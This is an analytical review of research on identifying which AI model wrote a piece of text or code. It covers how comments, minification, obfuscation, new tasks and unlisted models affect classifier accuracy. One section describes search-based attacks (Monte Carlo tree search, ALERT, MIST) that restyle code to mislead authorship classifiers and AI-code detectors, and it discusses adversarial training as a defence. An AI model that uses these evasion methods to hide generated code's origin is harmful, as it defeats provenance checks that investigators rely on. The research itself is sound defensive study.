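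The models wrote two separate sets of solutions, so this comparison isolates the effect of comments less well than deleting them from finished programs would. The instruction to explain the code probably also produced more comments than users normally get. Still, comments are short pieces of prose, and prose is itself strong evidence of which model wrote it. Comments are also the easiest part of a program to remove, so accuracy measured with comments is a poor guide to accuracy on minified code.

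### Twenty models, minified and mangled

In *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers can still identify the model that wrote a program after its comments, layout and local names are removed. They wrote 250 tasks for Node.js, a system that runs JavaScript on servers. One was to build a service that shortens web addresses. Twenty models answered each task ten times, producing 50,000 programs. The researchers made minified, mangled, obfuscated and deobfuscated copies of every program, and used 80% of the programs for training and 20% for testing.

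The table shows the accuracy of five of their classifiers. The researchers built CodeT5-JSA by adapting a neural network already trained on code. CodeBERT and Longformer are also neural networks. XGBoost combines many simple decision rules, and its only input was weighted counts of up to 400 different tokens.

| Classifier | Five GPT variants: original | Mangled | Deobfuscated | Twenty models: original | Mangled | Deobfuscated |
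|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5-JSA | 95.8% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 86.0% | 83.6% | 79.9% |
| Longformer | 94.3% | 89.6% | 88.3% | 86.8% | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| CodeBERT | 94.3% | 89.3% | 86.8% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 75.5% |
| BERT | 90.2% | 86.4% | 84.1% | 82.0% | 76.6% | 72.6% |
| XGBoost | 88.7% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 75.8% | 73.3% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 20% | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The first test is hard because all five candidates come from one company. With five models from different companies, BERT identified the right one 97.9% of the time on original code. Mangling raised CodeT5-JSA's error rate from 4.2% to 10.0%, which is still far better than guessing. Tihanyi and colleagues left the results for minified code out of their table because accuracy was almost the same as on mangled code. Most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from deleting comments and layout, with little added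 by shortening local names.

With twenty candidates, CodeT5-JSA lost only 2.3 points to mangling, while the other three neural networks lost between 4.6 and 6.0. The smaller loss may partly reflect how CodeT5-JSA was trained. The paper's abstract reports 88.5% accuracy on original code with twenty candidates and 94.6% with ten, while the table reports 86.0% and 93.6%. According to the paper, using faster, less precise arithmetic cut training time with twenty candidates from 958 minutes to 111 and lowered accuracy by one to three points. The run in the table took 111 minutes, so the table probably reports the fast version and the abstract the slow one.

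That explanation doesn't account for every discrepancy. The paper's introduction reports 93% accuracy on mangled code, which is higher than any score for mangled code in the table. The table is the better guide because it at least compares the different forms of code under similar conditions.

The training data matters more than these discrepancies. The table lists separate training times for the original, mangled and deobfuscated programs, so the researchers appear to have trained a new classifier on each form. If so, the 90.0% shows how much of the fingerprint remains after mangling, but not how well a classifier trained only on original programs would identify the source of mangled ones. Bisztray and colleagues' test without comments has the same limitation. Armstrong's test on paraphrased passages showed that, with prose, this difference in training can have a very large effect.

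For code, though, training on altered examples is realistic, because minified code is easy to recognize and anyone can run Terser on their own training programs. Terser's settings vary, but an investigator can train on several. The scores for mangled code are therefore a better guide to what an investigator could achieve than the scores for paraphrased prose. They don't apply to attacks optimized to mislead a classifier.

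### Fully obfuscated code

Tihanyi and colleagues write that full obfuscation lowers accuracy, but their table has no results for it. They attribute the drop to length, because obfuscation makes programs longer and CodeT5-JSA processes only the first 512 tokens. If length is the whole problem, the fingerprint may still be present in the code past that limit. Minifying makes programs shorter, so more of each one fits within the 512 tokens, which may have offset some of the harm from losing the comments.

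The researchers also write that accuracy recovers substantially after deobfuscation, but readers can't check this without a score for the obfuscated programs. By the data-processing inequality, a deobfuscator can't add information about which model wrote the original. The deobfuscated results therefore imply that fully obfuscated programs from these twenty models must retain enough information for about 80% accuracy, at least with this study's obfuscator and deobfuscator and on similar tasks.

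### Does structure carry the fingerprint?

Tihanyi and colleagues conclude that their classifiers rely less on surface style than on "deeper structural and semantic regularities", meaning control flow and data flow. Their main argument is that accuracy stays high after mangling removes the names and comments.

Property names, the names of built-in functions and most of the program's text can survive mangling. These are matters of wording, but the argument assumes that whatever survives is structure. If a model always calls a field `createdAt`, that name will still be there after mangling with Terser's default settings. Tihanyi and colleagues name Terser but not the settings they used, so it is also unclear whether names like `totalPrice` survived.

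XGBoost's results weaken the argument further. It uses token counts, which don't record the order of the tokens, so it can't follow a value from one variable to another. Yet it lost only 2.2 points when the researchers mangled the code of the five GPT variants, less than any neural network did. On deobfuscated code, it was more accurate than BERT. Token counts do reflect structure indirectly, since a model that tends to write loops will use `for` more often than one that tends to use `filter`. But XGBoost's scores show that a classifier can attribute most mangled programs correctly without tracing data flow.

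The other evidence comes from comparing programs by GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini. The researchers measured how similar two programs were in wording, syntax and data flow, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Data-flow similarity averaged 0.40 when the same model had written both programs and 0.19 when different models had. The averages for wording were 0.25 and 0.04, almost the same gap, and those for syntax were 0.59 and 0.43, the smallest gap. These figures show that the models differ in data flow, but not that the classifiers used the difference. They also come from unaltered code.

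Structure seemed to matter little in the C programs. Bisztray and colleagues gave simpler classifiers measurements such as how deeply a program nests its loops and how many paths lead through it. None of the structural measurements changed accuracy by more than about 0.4 percentage points, whereas including or deleting comments changed it by two to three points. However, two programs with the same nesting depth and number of paths can have different designs, so subtler structural traits could still matter.

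Compiling a C program removes even more surface features than mangling does, because the resulting processor instructions have no comments, layout or, normally, local variable names. In *GoCoMA*, Choudhury, Maurya and colleagues (2026) compiled the same C programs, turned the resulting bytes into coloured pixels and used image-recognition networks to help identify which model wrote each one. Using the images alone, the networks were 65.1% to 71.5% accurate at choosing among all eight models, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Classifiers that read the source code were 91.9% to 94.1% accurate, but about ten points less accurate on a larger collection with several languages and kinds of code.

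The scores for source text need some caution. Two of them, 93.52% and 91.87%, are identical to scores that Bisztray and colleagues reported for similar classifiers with only five candidates. The macro-F1 scores are also too low to match the accuracies. With eight equally common candidates, an accuracy of 93.5% implies a macro-F1 of at least 0.92, but the paper gives 0.85. If the scores for the images are sound, some of the fingerprint survives compiling. The part that survives may not be purely structural, because a compiled file usually still contains function names and the messages the program prints.

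A direct test would remove every name and piece of text and train a classifier on the structure alone. Tihanyi and colleagues' collection would be a good starting point because it includes a syntax tree of each program, a diagram of how its parts fit together, but they didn't train a classifier on the trees. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than theirs, that comments, layout and local names are only part of what identifies a model's code, and that the rest is some mixture of structure and surviving words.

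### Had the classifiers seen the tasks before?

The scores may also be high because the classifiers were trained on the same models' other answers to the same tasks. Each of the twenty models answered every Node.js task ten times, and Tihanyi and colleagues don't report keeping all the answers to a task together in either the training set or the test set. If they split the programs at random, the training set contained an average of 7.2 of the same model's nine other answers to each test program's task.

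Recognizing the task wouldn't help by itself, since every model answered it, but a classifier could learn how each model usually handles that task. For the service that shortens web addresses, for example, it might learn that one model stores the addresses in a table with a certain name. That wouldn't help with other tasks, and an investigator's program will usually come from a task that isn't in the training set.

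The C programs have a similar problem. Each model answered each template about 13 times on average, with different values filled in. Bisztray and colleagues removed exact duplicates but deliberately kept programs that differed only in names, layout or comments. With a random split, the training set would contain about ten programs by the same model from the same template as a given test program. The researchers also tried programs from new templates and report that their classifier attributed GPT-4o's code with 99% confidence and GPT-4.1's with 100%. However, a classifier can be confident and wrong, and they don't say how many programs they tried.

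In a more informative check, Tihanyi and colleagues tested CodeBERT, trained on the original programs, on 500 new programs for tasks that weren't in their collection. They obtained the new programs directly from OpenAI to make sure that the service they had used to access the models wasn't adding a watermark. Accuracy was only 1% to 2% lower than before.

This is good evidence that the classifier hadn't simply memorized the tasks. With 500 programs, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, so the real loss in accuracy could be anywhere from close to zero to about four points. Even with a four-point loss, CodeBERT would be right about 90% of the time.

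But the check used only unaltered code, which keeps the comments and layout that can identify a model whatever the task. After mangling, a classifier has to rely more on property names, displayed text and the choice of functions, which depend heavily on what the program is for. Accuracy may therefore drop more on unfamiliar tasks when the code is mangled, and the score of 90.0% for the five GPT variants may be too high for mangled code from such tasks.

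Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by training on 2,641 exercises and testing on 228 others. Their classifier scored 92.7% on programs without comments, which is the best evidence from these studies that a classifier can recognize a model's code on an unfamiliar task without relying on comments. But names and layout were still intact, and all the exercises were short algorithm puzzles. Nobody has yet tested a classifier on programs that were written for unfamiliar tasks and then reformatted, renamed or minified.

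### Subtracting what the task dictates

Guo and colleagues also designed their classifier to disregard the task. Two correct programs for sorting a list have much in common whichever models wrote them. These similarities don't help identify the source, so the researchers tried to estimate and subtract them.

Their method starts with a neural network that turns each program into a list of 768 numbers, *h*. A second, smaller network uses *h* to compute another list of the same length, *c*, which is supposed to represent what the task dictates. The classifier receives only the difference:

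*s* = *h* − *c*.

Suppose each list had just two numbers, and *h* was (5, 3) for Claude's solution to an exercise and (5, 1) for Qwen's. If *c* was (5, 2) for both, subtracting it would remove the 5 that the solutions share, and the classifier would receive only the difference between the models, (0, 1) for Claude and (0, −1) for Qwen.

To teach the smaller network what to subtract, the researchers trained the whole system to minimize

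classification error + 0.2 × average of [1 − cos(*c*₁, *c*₂)],

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ belong to two solutions to the same exercise. The cosine, cos, is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the second term is smallest when all solutions to an exercise have matching values of *c*. The first term rewards the system for keeping whatever identifies the model in *s*.

On Java programs without comments, the classifier was right 93.2% of the time using *s* and 92.7% using *h*, which has nothing subtracted. The test included about 912 such programs, so the subtraction gained roughly five correct answers, too few to rule out luck. The classifier was right 24.9% of the time using only *c*, about the same as guessing among four models. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that they had separated the task from the style.

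Another possible explanation for the result is that the smaller network produced the same *c* for every program. This would minimize the second term, but subtracting the same numbers everywhere would remove nothing about the task. The macro-F1 for *c* alone was 0.0996, exactly what a classifier would score by giving the same answer for every program. That score is equally consistent with *c* containing only information about the task and with *c* containing no information at all. The classifier's high accuracy is real in either case, but most of it doesn't come from the subtraction.

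### From one programming language to another

Guo and colleagues also trained a classifier on three of the programming languages and tested whether it could identify which model wrote code in the fourth. The table compares the results with those of classifiers trained on the test language itself. Guessing would score 25%.

| Test language | No comments: trained on it | No comments: trained on the other three | With comments: trained on it | With comments: trained on the other three |
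|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 96.2% | 90.3% | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Go | 96.3% | 83.9% | 99.1% | 96.7% |
| Java | 93.2% | 84.9% | 98.2% | 90.3% |
| Python | 85.3% | 69.7% | 98.2% | 93.5% |

Many of a model's habits evidently carry over from one language to another. A preference for long names or early exits can appear in any of the four languages. Scores were lowest on Python when the classifier had no Python to train on, and Guo and colleagues point out that Python's syntax is the least like the others'. C, Go and Java mark blocks with curly brackets, while Python uses indentation. But Python was also the hardest language when classifiers were trained and tested on the same language, so poor transfer only partly explains its low score. Training a single classifier on all four languages raised its F1 score on Python to about 0.90, which suggests that examples in other languages can help when the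 training data also includes Python.

Comments nearly closed the gap, raising accuracy on Python from 69.7% to 93.5% for the classifier not trained on Python. A model can write comments in much the same English whatever the programming language, so a classifier can learn their style from Java and recognize it in Python.

These scores don't show whether translating a program would hide its source, because the models wrote all the Python directly. If a different model translated a program from Java into Python, its own habits would probably show in the names, functions and comments, as happens with translated prose. Tihanyi and colleagues list automatic conversion between languages among the changes researchers still need to test.

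## Code restyled to mislead the classifier

Formatters and minifiers make the same changes to a program regardless of which classifier is used. An attacker can instead try many small changes and keep those that shift the classifier's prediction. For example, if the classifier associates `while` loops with another author, the attacker rewrites a `for` loop as a `while` loop. If the type of loop doesn't affect the prediction, the attacker tries a different change.

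Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019), in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, were the first to automate restyling code to mislead a classifier. They and most later researchers who attacked code attribution worked on code by human programmers, so the results apply only indirectly to classifiers that identify AI models.

### The altered program still has to work

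An attacker restyling code can't make many of the edits that would be harmless in prose, because a small slip can stop the program from compiling or change its result. A paraphraser can swap a word for a near-synonym and lose little, but an attacker who renames a variable has to rename it everywhere and avoid names already in use. Turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop means setting the counter before the loop and increasing it inside.

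The same constraint makes the result easier to check. The attacker can compile the altered program, run it on test inputs and discard it if the output has changed. Yuan and colleagues had no such test for their rewritten summaries and had to rely on another AI model's judgement.

Passing the tests doesn't prove that two programs always behave alike. In one of their changes, Quiring and colleagues replace a C++ string, which can grow as needed, with a fixed-size array. In their example the array holds 1,000 characters, so the two versions behave the same until someone enters a longer text.

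### A search guided by the classifier's scores

Quiring and colleagues collected 1,632 C++ programs by 204 people who had each solved the same eight problems in the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming contest. They first ran every program through a formatter, because layout is easy to disguise. A classifier that used only layout identified 27.5% of the programmers before formatting and 4.5% afterwards.

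They then rebuilt two existing classifiers, training them on seven problems and testing them on the eighth. One used words, symbols and syntax, while the other, a neural network, used only words and symbols.

The attacker could make 36 kinds of change, such as swapping loop types, moving part of a function into a new one, printing output with a different command or renaming variables. The attacker didn't know how the classifiers worked but could submit any program and see the score for each programmer.

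Trying one change at a time often fails because some changes have a clear effect only when combined. In an invented example, the classifier gives the true author a score of 80%. Changing the loop leaves the score at 80%, and changing the print command lowers it to 79%, but making both changes lowers it to 45%.

Quiring and colleagues therefore used Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from Go programs, and treated each change to the code as a move in a game. The search tries sequences of up to five changes and uses the classifier to score the results. It then makes the first change from the sequences that scored best on average, and searches again from the altered program. It stops when the classifier outputs the desired answer, the scores stop improving or it reaches a set limit.

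They tested hiding the author and imitating a chosen one separately:

| Result | Words, symbols and syntax | Words and symbols only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 90.4% | 88.4% |
| Hiding succeeded | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| Imitation succeeded, with two sample programs by the target | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| Imitation succeeded, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The hiding test used only programs that the classifiers had attributed correctly, so their accuracy started at 100% and fell to about 1%. Imitation was harder, but with 204 candidates a random answer would name the target only about 0.5% of the time. Yuan and colleagues' rewriter succeeded less often with only four candidates, but it had no access to the scores of the classifiers it was meant to mislead.

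Most successful disguises changed fewer than five lines in programs that averaged 74 lines. Misleading the first classifier sometimes took little more than adding an `include` statement, which makes a library available to the program. Imitating another programmer usually meant changing up to ten lines. In one case, the attacker switched to `while` loops, a different output command and a custom name for a number type, all habits of the target programmer.

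Every altered program gave the same output as before on the contest's test file. Fifteen students and professionals tried to tell altered programs from unaltered ones and were right 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They made only 90 judgements, too few to show whether people can spot the changes.

### Attacking without access to the classifier

An investigator can keep a classifier private so an attacker can't see its scores. Quiring and colleagues tested this by training a stand-in on other programs by the same people and running the search against it. Imitation then succeeded 52% of the time against the first classifier, down from 77.3%. Part of the drop probably comes from less training data, since each classifier had three programs per person instead of seven. Of the altered programs that fooled the stand-in, 79% also fooled the real classifier.

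A stand-in classifier should be easier to build for AI models, since the attacker can buy as many sample programs as needed. Guo and colleagues' classifier, which identifies which of four models wrote a program, reached an F1 score of 0.88 on Java without comments when trained on a tenth of the training data, or roughly 1,060 programs, and 0.93 when trained on all of it.

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, went further and gave the attacker no information about the target classifier or its task. They studied code classifiers in general, not attribution. Their method inserts text that doesn't change what the program does, such as comments, unused variables and functions that never run, and uses openly available code models to decide where to put it. It succeeded up to 64% of the time against larger language models for code. But the insertions are conspicuous, with variable names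 like `unused_var_3456`, and a tool that deletes unused code would remove many of them. Quiring and colleagues had ruled out junk code for the same reason.

### Preset changes and guided renaming

The classifiers that Quiring and colleagues attacked are now old. In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (June 2025), Dipongkor, Yao and Moran fine-tuned seven language models to identify which human programmer wrote a piece of code. On 198 people's short solutions to LeetCode exercises, these models were 60% to 74% accurate, compared with 32% for an older neural network.

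The researchers had GPT-4o make 28 preset changes, one at a time, to 4,072 programs, producing 114,016 altered versions. LeetCode's automatic tests accepted only 41.85% of them. Some of the requested changes probably caused failures themselves. For example, swapping the order of a function's inputs breaks a program if LeetCode still supplies them in the old order. The researchers discarded the versions that failed, as well as those in which GPT-4o hadn't made the requested change or had made others too, which left 35,498.

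A single change misled the six fully fine-tuned models between 15.7% and 28.7% of the time. The rate was 42.2% for the older network and 56.6% for Code Llama, which the researchers could only partly fine-tune. DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate on unaltered programs but also the easiest of the six to mislead, even when all the models were tested on the same programs.

Dipongkor and colleagues conclude that language models resist attack better than the older network. But GPT-4o made its changes without using the classifier's answers, so its low success rates are weak evidence of how well the models would resist an attack that did use them. The researchers also tried ALERT, an existing method that measures how much each variable name affects the classifier's confidence and replaces the most influential names first. ALERT succeeded 72% of the time on average against five of the models, while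 GPT-4o's renaming succeeded 21% of the time.

Guidance explains only part of the gap. GPT-4o changed only the style of names, for example from `total_price` to `totalPrice`, whereas ALERT could choose new words. ALERT also had access to the pretrained model from which each classifier was built. An investigator could remove many of these disguises by mangling both the suspicious program and the training programs, and Tihanyi and colleagues' classifiers stayed fairly accurate on mangled code. Mangling wouldn't undo changes to loops or function calls.

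Instead of training a classifier, some attribution methods prompt a general-purpose language model to compare the unknown program with a known one by each candidate programmer. If the model returns only a name, the attacker has no scores to show which changes are helping, but can still keep changing the program until the model returns a different name.

### Training on altered code

The clearest evidence that training can help comes from work on telling AI-written code from human-written code. In July 2025, Yin, Li and colleagues attacked a detector called CodeGPTSensor in *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training*. They used about 511,000 pairs of programs, each with one version by a human and one by GPT-3.5.

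The MIST attack renames variables and replaces structures with equivalent ones, such as `x+=y` with `x=x+y`. It creates many variants of a program, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats. It favors variants that lower the detector's confidence in the right answer while keeping the new names natural and the edits short. The detector could be very sensitive to such edits. In one example, renaming a loop counter from `j` to `n` changed its answer from AI (99.99% confidence) to human (99.95% confidence).

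To defend the detector, Yin and colleagues used adversarial training. They ran MIST on a tenth of the detector's training programs, then trained the detector further on a mixture of 70% original and 30% altered programs.

| Detector | Java, original | Java, altered | Python, original | Python, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 96.7% | 32.5% | 99.2% | 26.0% |
| After adversarial training | 97.0% | 94.4% | 99.2% | 96.9% |

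The training restored most of the lost accuracy without reducing accuracy on original programs. MIST probably works less often than the low scores before training suggest. In a separate test, it changed the detector's answer for 53.8% of the Java programs and 60.2% of the Python programs that the detector had classified correctly, which would leave accuracy at roughly 45% and 40%.

The original detector also made opposite errors in the two languages. It caught only 6.5% of the AI programs in the altered Java set, while its scores on the altered Python set imply that it labelled almost every human program as AI-written. Small edits can therefore get a person's code flagged as AI-written, as well as help a model's code escape detection.

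Yin and colleagues tested both detectors on the same altered programs, which evidently targeted the original detector. An attacker could run the search again on the retrained detector, much as Yuan and colleagues' forger adapted to an added candidate. The table doesn't show how well the retrained detector would withstand that.

Yin and colleagues compared four attacks and found that a detector usually withstood an attack best when it had been trained on that attack. Training on programs produced by MIST also protected well against the other attacks, but training on those produced by ALERT gave weaker protection against MIST.

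### From human programmers to AI models

No published study appears to test whether a classifier can identify which AI model wrote a program after another model has rewritten it. *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026) lists passing code through another model among the ways to hide its origin, but its subject is watermarks.

Recent benchmarks test attribution and the detection of disguised code separately. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) describes a competition with one task for naming the model family and another for recognizing code that a model generated to mimic human work. *AICD Bench* (2026) makes the same division. The second task in both benchmarks does not involve identifying which model wrote the disguised code.

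The closest test comes from *Detection of LLM-Paraphrased Code and Identification of the Responsible LLM* (2025), which presents a classifier that identifies the AI model that paraphrased a human's program, rather than the program's original author. It uses traits such as naming and structure. The work suggests that models leave traces when they rewrite code, as they do with prose.

Rewritten code can also keep traces of the original. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), a plagiarism detector could match programs rewritten by three AI models to their originals. The rewrites by ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini were the hardest to match and compiled most often, so a better disguise needn't mean more broken code. Unlike an attribution classifier, though, a plagiarism detector has the original program to compare with.

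The results on human programmers show that a guided search is a serious threat to model attribution. The search needs only a set of labels and their scores, whether the labels stand for people or models. The classifiers are also similar. Tihanyi and colleagues used CodeBERT to identify AI models, and Dipongkor and colleagues misled a version of CodeBERT that identified people. A classifier trained on unaltered code would probably do badly against an attacker who can see its scores.

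These success rates shouldn't be applied directly to model attribution. ALERT succeeded 67% to 80% of the time against classifiers that identified which of 198 programmers wrote a program, but only 20.6% of the time on Java and 6.2% on Python against CodeGPTSensor. One likely reason is that the first classifiers had about 24 short programs per programmer to learn from, while CodeGPTSensor had only two classes to separate and a huge number of examples of both. Model attribution is closer to the second case, with few candidates and plenty of training data, so ALERT's renaming alone may work less well. MIST fooled CodeGPTSensor more than half the time by changing the code's structure as well as renaming.

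GPT-4o also wasn't one of the 198 programmers, so the classifiers couldn't attribute its edits to it. If the rewriter were one of the candidates, the classifiers might attribute the code to it, as happened with prose rewritten by ChatGPT. That would help hide the source model but make it harder to imitate a third one.

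## New models, new subjects and many candidates

In most of the disguise tests so far, the classifier started with a high score on undisguised output because it had been trained on the same models and the same kind of task as in the test. An investigator can't count on such a match, because a suspicious text may come from a model released after the classifier was trained or cover a subject missing from the training texts, and dozens of models could have written it. Any of these can lower accuracy even without disguise, and a test that measures only the damage from rewriting leaves out that loss.

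### New prompts for familiar models

Sun and colleagues tested the mildest of these changes, in which only the prompts change. They had four small instruct models answer prompts from four collections. UltraChat consists mainly of synthetic dialogues, Cosmopedia was built for generating training text, and LMSYS-Chat and WildChat record what real users asked chatbots. The researchers trained one classifier on the replies to each collection and tested it on the replies to all four. Guessing among the four models would score 25%.

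| Tested on | Trained on UltraChat | Cosmopedia | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 96.3% | 95.7% | 94.7% | 95.1% |
| Cosmopedia | 98.9% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| LMSYS-Chat | 89.9% | 88.3% | 91.8% | 90.2% |
| WildChat | 92.4% | 94.9% | 92.0% | 95.7% |

Training on a different collection from the one used for testing lowered a classifier's score by at most 3.7 points. The choice of test collection mattered more. Replies to LMSYS-Chat prompts were the hardest to attribute, even for the classifier trained on them, while every classifier did well on Cosmopedia.

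New prompts alone therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy only a little, unless they ask for a different kind of writing. For example, Modarres and colleagues' classifier did poorly on text that models produced by rewriting or combining notes.

### Candidates that resemble one another

Similar candidates reduce accuracy more than new prompts do. Sun and colleagues' classifier was 59.8% accurate across four sizes of Qwen2.5, which share much of their training. When it had to distinguish only the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions, accuracy was 63.1%, compared with 50% for guessing, and it reached 85.5% on the easiest pair. For pairs of small instruct models from different companies, accuracy ranged from 96.1% to 99.9%.

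A rough calculation shows how similarity and the number of candidates combine. To name the right model out of *k*, a classifier has to prefer it to each of the *k* − 1 others. If every such comparison came out right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then

accuracy = *p*^(*k* − 1).

Applied to the pairwise scores, this rule predicts 96% accuracy for Sun and colleagues' five chat models and 49% for the four Qwen sizes. The actual figures were 97.1% and 59.8%. The rule is too pessimistic because the comparisons aren't independent. If a reply is full of one model's habits, a classifier can rule out all the rivals at once. But the rule correctly predicts that adding candidates lowers accuracy more when pairwise accuracy, *p*, is lower. By this rule, going from four candidates to twelve lowers accuracy from 97% to 90% if *p* is 99%, and from 61% to 17% if *p* is 85%.

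Having many candidates is therefore not a big problem if the models write differently. Tihanyi and colleagues correctly identified which of twenty models had written the program for 86% of unaltered JavaScript programs. But long lists tend to include several versions of the same model, and adding more of these lowers accuracy much more than adding a model from another company.

### When the true source is not on the list

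A closed-set classifier tends to attribute an unlisted model's text to one particular listed model. When Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of training, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's replies to ChatGPT, along with most of Claude's and Gemini's. It attributed 76.0% of DeepSeek's replies to Phi-4, which Microsoft trained partly on synthetic text.

Yuan and colleagues' forger made classifiers name a chosen model 60.8% of the time. Undisguised text from Grok, which was not among the candidates, was attributed to ChatGPT more often than that, although the texts and classifiers were different. Someone who wants to avoid being traced to a particular model may not need a rewriter if they use a model too new to be among a classifier's candidates.

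More text doesn't fix this. If an investigator had a hundred replies from the unlisted Grok, the classifier would attribute about eighty to ChatGPT, which would look like strong evidence that ChatGPT wrote them. Collecting more replies averages out random errors, but here the classifier makes the same error most of the time.

Disguise tests rarely measure the accuracy lost to texts from unlisted models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier correctly identifies the source of 97% of originals and 50% of paraphrases from listed models, and that 30% of suspicious texts come from unlisted models. A disguise test would show accuracy falling from 97% to 50%. But the classifier gets every text from an unlisted model wrong, so its accuracy in use would be about 68% on originals and 35% on paraphrases.

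### Rejecting unknown authors of whole books

A classifier can also give no answer when its confidence is low. *MULTIGHOSTBENCH* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 928 generated books averaging about 59,000 words, in English, German, Italian, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. Five models wrote the books: Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 235B and gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. Each model wrote in segments, working from an outline, the previous segment and a running summary. The researchers cut 1,500 tokens from both ends of every book so that titles, author names and dates couldn't reveal the source.

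The researchers chose one confidence threshold for each classifier and language and used it in every test, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance whether a text was of a familiar kind. If a classifier's confidence fell below the threshold, it named no model. That counted as an error when the true author was on the list and as a success when it wasn't. They created unknown authors by leaving one model at a time out of training.

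The table shows macro-F1 in four of the languages for classifiers trained on 10 to 30 books per model. XLM-RoBERTa is a multilingual neural network. The other classifier counts words, short character strings, and patterns of punctuation and spacing.

| Language | XLM-RoBERTa: familiar books | New genres | Unknown model | Counts: familiar books | New genres | Unknown model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
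| English | 1.000 | 0.924 | 0.334 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| German | 0.949 | 0.775 | 0.660 | 0.803 | 0.659 | 1.000 |
| Italian | 0.956 | 0.676 | 0.203 | 0.896 | 0.725 | 1.000 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.441 | 0.869 | 0.633 | 0.992 |

XLM-RoBERTa did almost perfectly on familiar books but often failed to reject unknown authors. More training data could make this worse. In English, it scored 0.485 on unknown authors when trained on one to five books per model, but 0.334 when trained on more. Greco and colleagues suggest that the additional books made it overconfident, so it attributed unknown authors' books to models it had been trained on.

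The counting classifier rejected unknown authors much better, but a classifier that rejected every book would get a perfect score on that test and zero on the other two. In German, when the counting classifier had to answer, its first choice was right for every familiar book and every book in a new genre. The threshold lowered those scores to 0.803 and 0.659, only because the classifier withheld correct answers. For an investigator, no answer is usually better than a false accusation, but the classifier rejected unknown authors without also rejecting many books by known models only in English and Chinese, where it scored at least 0.946 on all three tests.

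Greco and colleagues had only ten books per language for tuning the threshold, which makes it hard to set well. This may be why XLM-RoBERTa's threshold ranged from 0.49 in Italian, where it accepted most texts from unfamiliar sources, to 0.86 in German. The test sets were also small, with 28 English books in familiar genres and 33 in new ones.

The new-genre test was harder than its name suggests. In training, all of DeepSeek's books were fiction, while Gemini Pro's were histories and biographies, some of which also covered health or hobbies. In the test, DeepSeek wrote histories and biographies and Gemini Pro wrote fiction. A classifier that had learned to associate fiction with DeepSeek would therefore tend to attribute Gemini Pro's fiction to DeepSeek, whereas a subject new to all the models would only have removed that clue. The scores on familiar books are probably a little too high,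 since the genre helped identify the model.

### New languages

Greco and colleagues also trained classifiers on books in one language and tested them in another. The models wrote each book directly in its own language, so none were translations. XLM-RoBERTa transferred well between some pairs (macro-F1 of 0.981 from Italian to Spanish) and badly between others (0.333 from English to Chinese). Classifiers trained on Russian books averaged only 0.410 in the other five languages.

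The counting classifier scored zero for every pair of languages when trained on the larger set of books. Greco and colleagues conclude that the clues it uses depend largely on the language. However, in their tests without the confidence threshold, where it had to give an answer, the version trained on Italian scored 0.963 on Spanish books and 0.902 on Russian ones, though only 0.175 on Chinese ones. It evidently could tell the models apart in Spanish and Russian, but its confidence never reached the threshold. Among other things, the classifier measures where punctuation, numbers and spaces fall after a placeholder replaces every letter. Those patterns can carry over to another alphabet, but Chinese has its own punctuation and doesn't put spaces between words.

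A classifier with a rejection rule can score low either because the fingerprint is gone or because the rule rejected samples that still carry it. A better threshold can fix only the second problem.

### Code from 77 models

For code, the broadest test is *AICD Bench*, published in February 2026, which covers 77 models and nine programming languages. Its attribution task is to identify the model's family, such as Llama or Qwen, instead of the exact model. The twelve possible answers are eleven families and "human". The classifiers trained on 500,000 programs. Some test programs came from models in the training data, and others came from unseen models in the same families.

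The classifiers' average macro-F1 was 0.149 for familiar models and 0.046 for new ones. Random guessing on the whole test set scored 0.057. These averages mostly reflect classifiers that had learned almost nothing. Ten of the fifteen scored below 0.08 on the whole test set, and many of them gave nearly every program the same label. The best, a general-purpose neural network called ModernBERT, scored 0.328, followed by two networks designed for code, UniXcoder (0.266) and CodeBERT (0.237). The chatbot Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the list of families and a description of each one's habits, did no better than random guessing, scoring 0.055.

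ModernBERT correctly identified 99.6% of the human programs and 80.7% of those from OpenAI's models, but only 7.0% of those from DeepSeek's. It attributed more than half of Gemini's programs to Gemma, Google's family of open models, and labeled 47.6% of the StarCoder family's programs as human-written.

OpenAI's family consisted of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, while DeepSeek's ranged from a 1.3-billion-parameter base model to the reasoning model R1. The classifier therefore has to give the same label to programs that may look quite different. Even the base and instruct versions of a single model can differ enough for a classifier to separate them, as Sun and colleagues found with Qwen's prose. Another problem is that StarCoder's family includes several base models, which were trained to continue code mostly written by people and tend to continue it in the same style.

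Family labels still apply to new releases, since GPT-6 is still "GPT", but a classifier can reliably recognise a new model's family only if the model writes like earlier ones in that family. In these families new models often didn't, as the score of 0.046 shows.

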